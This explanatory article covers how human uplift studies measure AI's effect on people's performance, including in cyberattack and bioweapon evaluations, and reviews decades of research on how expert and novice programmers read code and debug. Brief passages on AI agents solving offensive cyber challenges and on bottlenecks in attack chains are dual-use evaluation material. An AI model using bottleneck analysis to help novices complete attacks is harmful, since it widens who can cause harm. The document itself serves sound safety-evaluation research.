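# Designing human uplift studies around what separates novice from expert programmers

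## What is a human uplift study, and what is a bottleneck?

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give AI to some participants and withhold it from the rest, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Uplift is the change in performance that AI makes relative to a stated alternative, such as ordinary web search. Governments and AI companies run these studies to find out whether AI would help people do serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Other researchers use the same design for other questions, such as whether AI makes programmers or lawyers more productive.

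The field is young and fairly small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discussed 16 studies with 16 people who had run such studies or were running one in the summer of 2025. Six of the studies were about biology, and the others covered software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and social science. Seven examined, at least in part, what an attacker could do with AI's help. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

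### Measuring the difference

When people either finish a task or don't, uplift is the success rate of the AI group minus that of the control group, which works without AI. Suppose 200 students spend an afternoon on a security puzzle. If 30 of the 100 with a chatbot and the web solve it, and 20 of the 100 with only the web do, the uplift is 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points.

With groups of this size, a ten-point difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the chatbot may have doubled the success rate or had no effect.

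Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose dividing performance with AI by performance without it, instead of subtracting. This gives a ratio of 1.5 for the students. The ratio has no units, so one can compare tasks with different kinds of score. But a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give a ratio of 2, though the first adds one successful person in every hundred and the second adds forty. The ratio is also limited when performance is measured as a success rate, because the rate can't exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should plan to detect, and no AI could produce that if more than a fifth of the control group succeed.

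When nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability, something the user could not have done at all before. That standard seems too easy to meet. If none of 100 control participants succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and one lucky success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite. Subtracting the rates gives one percentage point in that case, which seems a fairer description. But the difference can't be large when most people can do the task without AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) mentions volunteers who mostly succeeded at a laboratory protocol without AI. The safest practice is probably to report both success rates, so that readers can calculate either measure.

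If participants chose their own groups, the keener or more practised ones might pick AI, and the comparison would mix their skill with the effect of the tool. Researchers therefore assign participants at random. According to the glossary in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), random assignment makes it possible to attribute a difference in outcomes to the intervention rather than to pre-existing differences.

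Random assignment reliably makes groups comparable only when there are enough people. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly split eight of the AI company's employees, none with much robotics experience, into two teams of four. Both teams had to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, but only one could use Anthropic's model Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half the time. The experiment clearly shows how an uplift study works, but it is weak evidence because teammates affect one another's results, so it amounts to one comparison between two teams.

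### Why a model's test score is not enough

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions or exercises that a computer can mark, is a far cheaper way to test a model than a human uplift study. The score describes only the model, though, and a person using it must still ask for the right thing, notice wrong answers, apply the model's advice on an actual machine, and decide what to try when it fails. Paskov and colleagues conclude from earlier research that benchmarks alone poorly predict what happens once people use a system.

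The gap can be positive or negative. The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, found that models from 2023 could sometimes coach a user or help with troubleshooting in ways that web search could not. But they were often wrong, and the institute thought they might make a novice less capable. A person can also get more out of a model than it achieves alone, for example by supplying a detail it lacks. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to include a third condition in which the AI attempts the task by itself. Without it, researchers can't tell whether participants did more than pass on the model's output.

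For offensive cyber skills, meaning those used to attack a computer system, the usual task in both kinds of test is a capture-the-flag challenge. This is a security exercise on a purpose-built system, in which the participant tries to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. Scoring is easy because a participant either recovers the text or does not. An actual operation is longer and takes the form of an attack chain, a sequence of dependent steps. Someone who fails at one step usually has nothing to work on at the next. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-known version of the chain with seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal.

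"Access to AI" can also mean different things. A chatbot answers questions and leaves the rest to the user, while an agent runs commands itself, reads the results and acts on them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave an agent the same challenges that people with 2025 chatbots had mostly struggled with, and it solved each of them in under an hour. Anthropic describes a progression in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work. Uplift studies are best suited to measuring the first stage.

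### Bottlenecks

The steps of a chain depend on one another, so help with one step may not change how many people reach the end. Suppose 100 people try to repair a fault in an unfamiliar program. Ninety can install the program and get it running, twenty can find the fault, and fifty could write the repair if somebody showed them the fault. Now suppose AI makes one of these steps trivial for everybody.

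How many people finish without AI depends on whether those who have one skill tend to have the others. If the skills are unrelated, the share who finish is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9 people out of 100. If everyone who can do a harder step can also do the easier ones, then everyone who can do the hardest step finishes, which is 20 people.

| Step that AI makes trivial | Finishers if the skills are unrelated | Finishers if the harder skill implies the easier ones |
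|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 20 |
| Installing the program | 10 | 20 |
| Finding the fault | 45 | 50 |
| Writing the repair | 18 | 20 |

Real skills presumably fall somewhere between the two columns. A bottleneck is a step that stops many people and whose removal would raise the number who finish. In both columns, finding the fault is the bottleneck. Perfect help with installation would add at most one finisher, even though ten people needed that help.

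Both halves of the definition matter. Half of the participants cannot write the repair, yet in the right-hand column help with it changes nothing, because everyone who lacks that skill has already failed to find the fault. The bottleneck also moves once AI finds the fault for everybody, because writing the repair then becomes the step that holds people back.

Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck a little differently, as an attack stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker. They judge the hurdles by the time, effort and knowledge the stage requires and by how well it scales. They draw on records of past incidents and experts' estimates, and acknowledge that putting numbers on these factors is subjective. These measures are sensible for defenders who must decide where to spend money, but they don't directly show who gets stuck, since a stage can take everyone a lot of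 time and effort without stopping anyone.

The robot experiment had the kind of bottleneck that stops people. By lunch, the team without Claude had not connected a computer to its robot. It had believed some incorrect claims online and discarded the easiest method, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Once the team had the robot's video feed, it wrote its control program faster than the team with Claude did. So Claude's advantage lay largely in one early step. The final score of seven tasks to six may well understate that advantage, because the hint gave the control team some of the help that the other team had received from Claude.

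The reverse can also happen, where help early in a task does little to improve the final result. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK institute. Novices gained most on the first questions of an attack chain, but there was little statistically reliable uplift in completing a whole chain.

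### What a result can support

Researchers judge an experiment by several kinds of validity, three of which come up constantly in this field.

- Construct validity: do the tasks, scores and participants stand for the thing the study is meant to be about?
- Internal validity: did AI access, and nothing else, cause the difference between the groups?
- External validity: would the same effect appear with other people, tasks and settings?

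The study of students solving a puzzle could fail on any of these. Recovering a flag may have little to do with a real intrusion, some students in the control group may have used a chatbot on their phones, and students may not behave like criminals. Strength in one respect doesn't make up for weakness in another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a well-run trial with a badly chosen outcome as "a credible answer to the wrong question".

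The same guidelines include a template sentence with blanks for the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the alternative and the period. For the students, it would read roughly: "Among students attempting one security puzzle, access to a particular chatbot changed the success rate by an estimated 10 percentage points (−2 to +22), compared with web search alone, over one afternoon." Any claim about professional attackers, harder puzzles or newer models would need further evidence.

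### A disputed word

Institutions define "uplift" differently. According to the guidelines, a 2025 RAND paper counts any increase in human performance from AI access, while the AI Safety Institute reserves the term for how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. The guidelines say that OpenAI rarely uses the word and has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants. They also say that Anthropic lacks a methodological definition. That is true of the early 2025 document they cite, but in November 2025 Anthropic's account of the robot experiment defined uplift as the difference in performance between people randomly assigned to work with AI and people assigned to work without it.

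The word "uplift" also implies that AI helps. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find that AI does not improve performance. Letting uplift be negative is more useful than inventing another term for cases where AI lowers performance.

Even if studies shared a definition of uplift, they could still compare AI with different alternatives. The AI Safety Institute compares it with internet search. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, bases its threshold for biological and chemical weapons on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, mentions a control group that Anthropic limited to "2023 level online resources". The same AI group could show a different uplift against each alternative.

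OpenAI drops the comparison with novices for cyber operations. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling such operations, for instance by automating them from end to end. The bottleneck here is the amount of skilled labour an attacker needs, and a model could remove it without teaching anyone anything. The next threshold, "Critical", concerns what a model can do without human intervention or with only a high-level goal, so a trial with human participants could not settle whether a model has reached it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached that level.

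Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which enables more people to launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the speed and scale of attacks. A study that counts how many participants finish mainly measures capability uplift, though the time they take also gives some evidence about throughput uplift.

Capability uplift matters most for people who cannot yet do the task. "Novice" and "expert" are relative labels for less and more skilled people in one kind of task, and each study has to draw its own line between them. The two groups differ in more than their scores. Since the 1980s, researchers have compared how novice and expert programmers store knowledge, look for faults and recover from failed attempts. Each difference they found is a possible bottleneck, and an uplift study can test whether AI makes up for it.

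## What do expert programmers know that novices do not?

Expert programmers carry a stock of familiar patterns in memory, and they use them to read code in large pieces. This is an ordinary example:

```
total = 0
count = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
    count = count + 1
average = total / count
```

Someone in their first weeks of programming reads six separate instructions. They have to work out that `total` starts at zero, that the loop adds each price to it, and that `count` goes up by one each time. An experienced programmer recognizes that the code averages the prices. They would probably also notice that it doesn't check for an empty list, because code that computes an average usually does. Without that check, an empty list leaves `count` at zero, and the last line divides by zero.

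Studies of programming call a stored pattern of this kind a schema or a plan. Détienne, in *Expert Programming Knowledge* (1990), describes a schema as a set of slots with typical contents. The schema for a counter has slots for its starting value (zero), its update (add one) and its context (a loop). When programmers fill one slot, they form expectations about the rest. Experienced programmers expected a loop after reading only that a program contained a whole-number variable called "I".

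Chunking means grouping many details into one meaningful unit, as the expert does with the six lines. People can keep only a few separate items in mind at once, so someone who packs six lines into one item has room for more of the program.

### Remembering programs

Strong chess players remember far more of a position than beginners do, and psychologists have found similar differences in electronics, music and physics. *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers* (McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues, 1981) looked for the same difference in 53 users of the programming language ALGOL W. The 24 beginners were starting their first course in the language and the 23 intermediates had just finished it. The six experts taught it and had more than 2,000 hours of programming experience.

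McKeithen and colleagues showed a working 31-line program to half of each group of experts, intermediates and beginners, and showed the other half the same lines in scrambled order. In each of five rounds, participants studied the lines for two minutes, then spent three minutes writing down what they remembered. With the working program, experts recalled more than beginners, and the gap grew from round to round. The proportions reported for each line add up to about 18 lines recalled per expert in the last round, 13 per intermediate and 7 per beginner. All of the experts and none of the beginners recalled the line that opened the first loop.

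Experts did not do significantly better than beginners on the scrambled program. If they had better memories in general, they should have kept their lead, so their advantage seems to depend on code that makes sense. But only three experts saw each version, and an experiment that small could easily miss a moderate advantage on scrambled lines.

In a second experiment, McKeithen and colleagues tested how people grouped the language's keywords in memory. Twenty-two people memorised 21 keywords and recalled the whole set 25 times. Words counted as a chunk if a person always recalled them together. Seven of the eight experts kept IF, THEN and ELSE together, as a program does, compared with one of the eight beginners. Some beginners grouped words by first letter or linked them into short stories such as "true is real then false".

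Unlike the beginners, the experts grouped the words by their function in a program, so their groupings resembled one another. The beginners' groupings were not significantly less organised than the experts', nor did they have fewer layers. McKeithen and colleagues warn that the link between grouping and expertise is only a correlation. Teaching beginners to group words as experts do might not make them better programmers.

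People can also form bigger chunks without recalling much more. Freeman, in *The Organization and Character of Programmers' Knowledge Concerning Software Bugs*, asked six professionals and ten undergraduate programmers to recall a set of software faults. The professionals recalled the faults in significantly larger chunks, but did not differ significantly from the undergraduates in how much they recalled.

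Experts' recall errors are also evidence for schemas. After a debugging task, experts in Détienne's study sometimes remembered a counter named J as I. They had apparently remembered that the variable was a counter but not what it was called, and filled in a usual name when they wrote the program down.

### When a program breaks convention

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich argued that experts understand programs using plans and conventions for combining those plans. They called the conventions rules of discourse. One such rule is that a variable's name should reflect its function.

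Soloway and Ehrlich wrote each test program in two versions, one that followed convention and one that broke it, and removed a line from each. Novices and experts then filled in the line that best completed the program, without being told its purpose. Détienne reports that experts did better overall, but that breaking convention lowered their scores more than it lowered the novices' scores. On the unconventional versions, experts tended to err by writing the conventional line even where it did not fit.

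A companion experiment in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)* (Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold, 1983) shows how large the effect can be. Students who had all taken at least two semesters of programming read a program that averages a series of numbers and stops when it reads 99999. The program was missing the line that set the starting value of the count.

In the conventional version, the total starts at 0 and a check keeps the final 99999 out of both the total and the count, so the missing line sets the count to 0. The unconventional version has no check, so it starts the total at −99999 to cancel the final 99999. The loop also counts that final number, so the missing line must set the count to −1. If the inputs are 4, 6 and 99999, the total ends at −99999 + 4 + 6 + 99999 = 10 and the count at −1 + 3 = 2, which gives the correct average of 5.

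Of the 47 students who saw the conventional version, 37 supplied the right line, compared with only 3 of the 44 who saw the unconventional version. Those three took four minutes on average, while the students who got it wrong took about two and a half. Students did worse on the unconventional version even though it was shorter and scored as easier on standard measures of complexity.

Part of this gap may have nothing to do with schemas, because seeing that the count must start at −1 takes an extra step of reasoning that would be hard for anybody. Soloway and Ehrlich's comparison with novices helps address this, since a program that was simply harder should trouble both groups. But the scores of novices who already do badly on conventional programs have less room to drop. The experts' typical mistake seems to be better evidence, because a theory of schemas predicts both that they will struggle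 and which wrong line they will write.

### What a program does and how it works

Novices also group code, but by type of line rather than by program. Adelson (1981), in *Knowledge Structures of Computer Programmers*, showed five novices and five experts 16 lines of code, one at a time and in a new random order in each of nine rounds. The lines came from three short programs, but the participants weren't told this. When the experts recalled the lines, they put the three programs back together, in the order a computer would run them. The novices put assignments with assignments and loops with loops.

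Adelson then found a task on which novices beat experts. People studied a flow chart of either what a program does or how it works, then saw the program and answered a question about one or the other. Novices and experts were equally fast when the chart and question matched. When the chart showed what the program does and the question was about how it works, novices were faster. Experts were faster when the chart showed how the program works and the question was about what it does.

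Adelson concluded that experts habitually represent a program by its purpose and novices by its mechanics, so each group is slow to switch to the other's way of thinking. A skill test that gives people a summary and then asks about details could therefore make experts look worse than novices. A chatbot's summary might have the same effect as the flow chart, though this experiment didn't include one.

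A later study, *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts* (Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz, 1993), found experts ahead on both kinds of knowledge. It compared 20 students who had just finished a first course in Pascal with 20 professionals who had a median of seven years' experience. Everyone studied a 135-line program for 15 minutes, then answered 11 questions from memory. When describing how two parts worked, professionals mentioned an average of 2.9 of four key points and students 0.85. In Adelson's study, novices may have outperformed experts because the programs were short or because the mismatched chart held the experts back. But the chart can't be the whole explanation, because novices also made relatively few errors on "how it works" questions when they saw only the code.

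Fix and colleagues paired most of their harder questions with easier ones about similar material. The table gives average scores for five of these pairs. A procedure is a named part of a program that other parts can run.

| Harder question | Experts | Novices | Easier question | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which procedures call which? | 6.03 of 7 | 3.40 of 7 | List the procedures | 4.25 of 7 | 2.85 of 7 |
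| What do two particular procedures achieve? | 5.2 of 7 | 2.8 of 7 | What does the whole program achieve? | 6.15 of 7 | 5.50 of 7 |
| Label complex patterns, such as a sort | 3.7 of 4 | 1.7 of 4 | Label simple patterns, such as a counter | 4 of 4 | 3.7 of 4 |
| What other names does the same data go by? | 3.55 of 7 | 1.43 of 7 | List the main variables | 4.80 of 7 | 3.90 of 7 |
| Which variables appear in which procedures? | 5.63 of 10 | 1.65 of 10 | Where do standard elements of a program go? | 9.3 of 10 | 9.1 of 10 |

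Experts did significantly better on every question on the left and on none of the easier questions on the right. The groups may still have differed on the easier questions. Experts listed more procedures, but the difference did not meet the strict threshold that Fix and colleagues used because they ran 11 tests. On two of the easier questions, nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, which would hide any difference.

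Novices could say what the whole program was for almost as well as professionals could, but they had much more trouble saying which piece of code did what and how the pieces were connected.

### Plans or control flow?

In a rival account, readers begin with control flow, the order in which a program's instructions run. They identify sequences, loops and branches, join these into larger structures, and only then work out what the code is for. Détienne classes Shneiderman and Mayer's (1979) model as an account of this kind, because in it readers process a program's syntax before its meaning.

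The best evidence for this view in Détienne's review comes from Nancy Pennington's 1987 experiments. After reading a short program, people answered questions about its control flow faster and more accurately than questions about its purpose. They also recognised a line faster when the line shown just before it came from the same control structure than when it served the same purpose. If plans were the main units of understanding, we would expect the reverse.

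However, the results varied with the language, the task and the complexity of the program. Cobol programmers found control flow harder to infer than Fortran programmers did, but were better at answering questions about how data moved through the program. After modifying a program, people understood its purpose better and its control flow apparently less well. In a study by Robert Rist, experts divided programs almost entirely by plan, while novices used both plans and syntax, but the experts relied less on plans when the programs were complex.

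Détienne concludes that the two accounts are compatible, which seems right. A loop can be a schema too, and a programmer can use a plan where one fits and trace the control flow where none does. When code has no helpful names, comments or familiar structure, experts run it in their heads with sample values, as Iris Vessey also observed in experts who were debugging. Détienne and Soloway found that experts did this even in conventional programs to check whether two plans interfered with each other. A student could also discover by tracing that the odd averaging program needs a count of −1.

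Plans can mislead programmers who don't trace the code. Détienne observed experts missing errors in a program because they strongly expected a particular value and did not check that it was there. So expertise includes knowing when to stop trusting a pattern, and a test with only conventional programs would not measure that.

### Small programs and student samples

The programs in these experiments were tiny by working standards, with the longest filling three printed pages. Rist's finding that plans cover less of a complex program suggests that short programs may exaggerate the role of plans. Short programs may also understate the difficulty of keeping track of distant parts that affect one another, which is hard to test when the whole program fits on one sheet.

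Several of the tasks were also artificial. Programmers normally keep the code in front of them, but Fix and colleagues took it away. Some of their professionals said that they usually read a program with a purpose, such as finding a fault, and that in the study they did not know where to focus. Fix and colleagues therefore claim only that experts can build a detailed picture of a program, not that they always do.

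Studies differed widely in whom they called "experts". They ranged from language instructors to professionals with seven years' experience, and Soloway and colleagues counted programmers as "advanced" after only two semesters. A difference between first-year and second-year students may not continue in the same direction among professionals. It is also unclear how much carries over to security work, since none of these experiments involved attacking or defending a system. The finding that experts recognise meaningful patterns probably does, because it has support from many fields, but the sizes of the gaps between novices and experts probably don't.

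### What a reference source could supply

Designers of an uplift study need to know which parts of this knowledge a novice could get from an outside source. For this, it is useful to distinguish between knowing a fact, recognising when it applies, and combining several pieces of knowledge into a working program. None of these experiments gave people a manual or a search engine, so what follows is an inference from where novices failed.

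Reference sources are good at supplying facts, such as what a loop does, how to calculate an average or why dividing by zero is an error. The control group often has web search, and in those studies AI can produce little uplift by supplying such facts, except by saving time.

Recognition is harder to look up, because reference works are mostly arranged by name. Someone who doesn't realise that a block of code is a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, won't think to look up "binary search". The novices in Fix and colleagues' study had taken courses that covered every operation in the program, including sorting and searching, yet on average they could label fewer than half of the complex patterns. Some had no doubt forgotten what they were taught, and a textbook might have been enough for them. The others needed help identifying what to look up. Because a user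 can give a chatbot the code itself, the chatbot might identify a standard algorithm that the user doesn't recognise.

A general reference can't describe how the parts of a particular program combine and affect one another. Every instruction in the odd averaging program is elementary, and a manual would explain each one, but it would also show a count starting at 0, which is wrong for this program. The novices who could not say which procedures called which had spent 15 minutes with a listing that contained that information. Fix and colleagues suspect that these novices read the program in an unhelpful order or lacked skill at running it in their heads, and more facts would not have solved either problem.

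## How do novices and experts find and recover from errors?

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and correcting it. It has six stages: noticing the failure, understanding the program, forming a hypothesis about the cause, locating the fault, repairing it and confirming that the repair works. People rarely go straight through them, because hypotheses turn out to be wrong and repairs fail. Error recovery is how they respond to these setbacks, and it usually means going back to an earlier stage.

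Schemas help programmers understand code quickly, but don't determine how programmers search for a fault or what they do when their first idea fails.

### One missing line

Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, gave 16 professional programmers in Brisbane a faulty program and recorded them thinking aloud as they debugged it. The program, in the language COBOL, printed a sales report grouped by branch, salesperson and customer. A customer's number should appear only beside that customer's first sale. To manage this, the program uses a flag, a variable that switches to "yes" when a new customer begins. In simplified form, the code that prints each sale contains these lines:

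```
if customer_changed == "yes":
    put the customer's number on this line
    customer_changed = "no"
```

Vessey deleted the last of these lines for half of the participants. Without it, the flag never returns to "no", so the number appears beside every sale after the first change of customer.

| Product sold | Customer number, correct report | Customer number, faulty report |
|---|---|---|
| Audio interface | 32911 | 32911 |
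| Keyboard | (blank) | (blank) |
| Power supply | (blank) | (blank) |
| CRT interface | 40015 | 40015 |
| Floppy controller | (blank) | 40015 |
| Power transformer | (blank) | 40015 |

Noticing the failure took little skill here because participants had both reports in front of them. To understand the program, they had to discover that a flag controls whether the number prints and that another part of the program turns the flag on.

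Forming the right hypothesis was harder. Participants stated 19 hypotheses about this version and a similar one. Nine were that the program failed to blank out the old line before printing the next, but then 32911 would have repeated too. Five were that the program failed to update its record of the previous customer, branch or salesperson, but then it would have kept detecting changes and printing totals, which it did not do. Only two hypotheses concerned the flag, and both came from the same expert.

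The faulty report contained evidence against the most common guesses. Vessey observed that people tended to look for a line they believed was missing instead of working out how the report would look without it.

Once a programmer suspects the flag, the remaining steps are quick. They locate the fault by finding where the flag should return to "no", and repair it with one line. To confirm the repair, they can trace a few sales through the code and check that each new customer's number still appears once.

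### Keeping several explanations open

Vessey classified participants by how smoothly they worked on this task. The eight who least often switched between activities, moved between parts of the program, or went back to re-examine the problem counted as experts. The other eight counted as novices, although they were also professional programmers.

The experts took 15 minutes 40 seconds on average, and the novices took 28 minutes 3 seconds. Vessey split each recording into episodes, stretches of work with a single goal, such as examining one part of the program. Novices needed about 27 episodes and experts about 18, but an episode lasted roughly a minute in both groups. The novices took longer mostly because they went through more episodes, and they often went back over code they had already read.

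This result follows partly from how the groups were defined, because anyone who keeps jumping around will both count as a novice and produce more episodes. Wrong repairs are somewhat better evidence. All five participants who proposed one were novices. This is not fully independent of the group definition either, since someone whose repair fails has to search again, but managers' separate ratings also put four of the five among the novices.

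The position of the missing line made a large difference to novices. The program checks for a new branch first, then a new salesperson, then a new customer. When the missing line was the reset for the branch flag, novices took an average of 20 minutes and experts 15. When it was the reset for the customer flag, novices took 36 minutes and experts 17. These averages are rough because each comes from only four people, but they suggest that a study with only easy faults could understate the difference between novices and experts.

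Four of the novices searched depth-first, meaning that they stuck with an early hypothesis. Some overlooked signs that it was wrong. Two kept proposing changes in the hope that one would work, and left the researcher to accept or reject them. Three other novices searched breadth-first, keeping other explanations open as they read, but they either failed to work out how the program fitted together or took very long to do so. All eight experts and one novice searched breadth-first and also built up a view of the whole system. Whether people began with the reports or the code made no apparent difference.

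The experts' first guesses were no better than the novices', but the experts were less committed to theirs. Gugerty and Olson (1986) reached a different conclusion after running two experiments, one in LOGO and one in Pascal. Their experts debugged faster and more successfully than novices, largely because they formed good hypotheses after less study of the code. The novices also often added new faults while looking for the original one.

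It is hard to say whether Vessey or Gugerty and Olson are right about first guesses. Vessey's comparison rests on only nine participants who stated any hypothesis aloud, and experts may form hypotheses too quickly to mention them, as Vessey suggests. Gugerty and Olson's participants could run the programs, while Vessey's worked from a listing, and this difference may have affected how each group made and tested their guesses.

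Professionals also keep several explanations open in much larger programs. Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, observed seven developers and analysed recordings of five more who stream their programming online. The 12 professionals worked on 17 debugging tasks in their own projects, the largest of which had more than a million lines of code. They voiced loose suspicions and went on gathering information, and seldom stated a hypothesis precise enough to test. One developer had four suspicions about why a form did not fill itself in, but worked through the program from the web page towards the server before settling on any of them.

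Vessey's experts tried to understand the whole system, but these professionals learned just enough to fix the fault, which Li and Coblenz describe as a strategy of avoiding knowledge. One of them knew less than 5% of the code of an operating-system kernel, the core of the software that runs a computer. This developer spent 52 minutes finding out which past change had introduced a problem, without reading the surrounding code. The problem turned out to be already fixed in the latest version.

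The two findings are compatible if experts need a view of only the parts that could bear on the fault. Vessey's participants could read most of the relevant code in a few minutes, but nobody can do that with a kernel. Both Vessey's experts and these developers put off choosing an explanation until they had more evidence.

The professionals Li and Coblenz observed spent, on average, 12% of their time reproducing the failure, 57% working out what was going on, 13% writing a fix and 18% checking it. Help that only sped up writing fixes would therefore have saved them little time. Li and Coblenz observed no novices, so it is unclear whether they divide their time differently.

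### Finding a fault and knowing how to fix it

A person who can't find a fault needs different help from one who can't repair it. In 1987, Katz and Anderson reported four experiments with students who knew LISP reasonably well. Most of the students' own errors were slips that they were unlikely to repeat. They struggled to locate faults, but could usually fix them once they had found them. Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly report in *A Think-aloud Study of Novice Debugging* that Katz and Anderson's students found it especially difficult to locate faults in programs written by somebody else, and took longer to understand those programs. Security exercises nearly always involve programs that the participant didn't write.

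This pattern probably holds only for people who know the language well enough. Whalley and colleagues gave 13 first-year students in New Zealand a series of faulty Python programs. One was a short function with two faults that counted votes using a dictionary, a Python structure that stores each value under a key. Another analysed rainfall and had 13 functions but only one wrong line. The program copied each month's readings without the impossible negative values, but then saved the original readings instead of the copy.

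Twelve of the 13 students repaired the rainfall program, but only seven repaired the much shorter dictionary function. They had practised little with dictionaries in their course. The comparison is imperfect, because the shorter function had more faults and came first. But it suggests that not knowing part of the language can prevent more people from repairing a program than having to search through more code of a familiar kind.

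Error messages often name a line, which should make the search easier, but novices who start at that line can still fail to correct the program. Gale and Sentance (2025), in *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python*, gave 73 English pupils, aged about 12 to 14, five short programs with two to four faults each. In 80% of their 322 attempts, the pupils' first change after an error message was on the line it named, but only 44% of attempts ended with a correct program.

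Gale and Sentance recorded the program each time a pupil ran it, but not what the pupil was thinking. They therefore could not tell whether pupils had failed to find the exact fault or had found it but did not know how to fix it. Many pupils changed a part of the faulty line that was already correct, which fits either explanation.

An error message can also point to the wrong line. In one exercise, the second line set a counter to the text "1" instead of the number 1. The program failed only two lines later, when it compared the counter with the number 12, so the error message pointed to the fourth line. In about half of the attempts at this exercise, pupils made changes to the fourth line that did not fix the fault. Li and Coblenz cite a survey in which developers reported that in the hardest cases the cause was especially far from the visible failure.

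Finding errors and fixing them can be separate bottlenecks, and the same person may struggle with one in a familiar language and with the other in an unfamiliar language. Researchers can't tell from a low score on a finished task whether the person had trouble finding errors or fixing them.

### What people do after a failed repair

Perkins and Martin studied novices in the 1980s and described their knowledge as fragile: "partial, hard to access, and often misused". Gale and Sentance summarise the four kinds of fragile knowledge that they distinguished:

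- Partial knowledge: the person has not fully learned the concept.
- Inert knowledge: the person has learned it but doesn't recall it when it is needed.
- Misplaced knowledge: the person recalls it in a situation where it doesn't apply.
- Conglomerated knowledge: the person combines several elements in a way that the language doesn't allow or that makes no sense.

Each kind probably needs different help. Someone whose knowledge is inert may need only a reminder, while someone with partial knowledge needs an explanation. People with misplaced knowledge are hard to help because they think they know the right method and so have no reason to ask about it.

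Perkins and other colleagues also described how school students reacted to difficulty. "Stoppers" gave up, while "movers" kept changing and running their code without pausing long enough to seem stuck. Some movers were tinkerers, who made one small change after another, and others went so fast that their changes could hardly have been deliberate.

Gale and Sentance's pupils often behaved like movers. When a pupil's program differed from the previous version, the median change was two characters. Of the 73 pupils, 66 removed at least one of the original faults, but 69 added at least one new fault, and 33 undid a correct repair.

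The feedback was poor, so some of the pupils' behaviour, including undoing correct repairs, may reflect how little they could learn from a failed attempt. If a program has several faults, it may still fail after someone fixes one of them, and the fix then appears to have done nothing. One pupil added a second fault to a line that already had one, and the error message would have stayed the same even if the pupil had then fixed the original fault. The editor's messages were also vague, such as "Bad input on line 2".

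Matthew Jadud's error quotient (2006) measures repeated failure to compile code. In many languages, programmers must first run a compiler, which translates their code into a form the computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Two consecutive attempts to compile add to the score only if both fail, and they add more if both fail with the same kind of error. The score is averaged over a session and lies between 0 and 1. A programmer who never fails twice in a row scores 0, and one who keeps getting the identical error scores close to 1.

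The error quotient is easy to measure because a computer can calculate it from logs, but it misses faults in programs that compile and then do the wrong thing, like the one in Vessey's sales report. It also can't distinguish a person who makes five careful attempts to fix a hard error from one who makes five random changes.

Counts of repeated runs are open to a similar objection. Gale and Sentance's pupils reran unchanged programs 4,809 times, which was 67% of all runs. In nearly half of these cases the program was broken, and the typical gap between those runs was about a third of a second, which looks more like repeated clicking than debugging. Most of the others came from a rock, paper, scissors exercise that uses random choices. Running that program several times is a sensible way to test it, but most pupils did so too quickly to check the results.

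Watching people closely gives a better idea of why some recover from errors and others don't. Whalley and colleagues chose three of their 13 students to span the range of ability and analysed them in detail. All three could see from the output what was going wrong, and all had gaps in their knowledge of Python.

The strongest of them, whom Whalley and colleagues call Djengo, did not know how to round a number up. He guessed there was a function called `ceil`, then noticed that the editor had not coloured it like a known function. He ran the code, read the error message and searched the web until he found out how to use it. Rounding up was the wrong fix, but what he learned from it soon led him to the right one.

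The weakest, Hugin, said he was "not good at dictionaries". He never looked up how to get a value out of one, and he gave up on the vote-counting function after 23 minutes. He did search for a way to capitalise the first letter of a word, but the program needed to ignore capitals. In the warm-up exercise he suggested the correct change and then failed to run the code to test it.

The third student, JoJo, often rewrote code he didn't understand. This sometimes introduced new faults, which he then failed to find. He still repaired every program he had time to start, so inefficient recovery can succeed if there is enough time. Such a person could fail under a short time limit.

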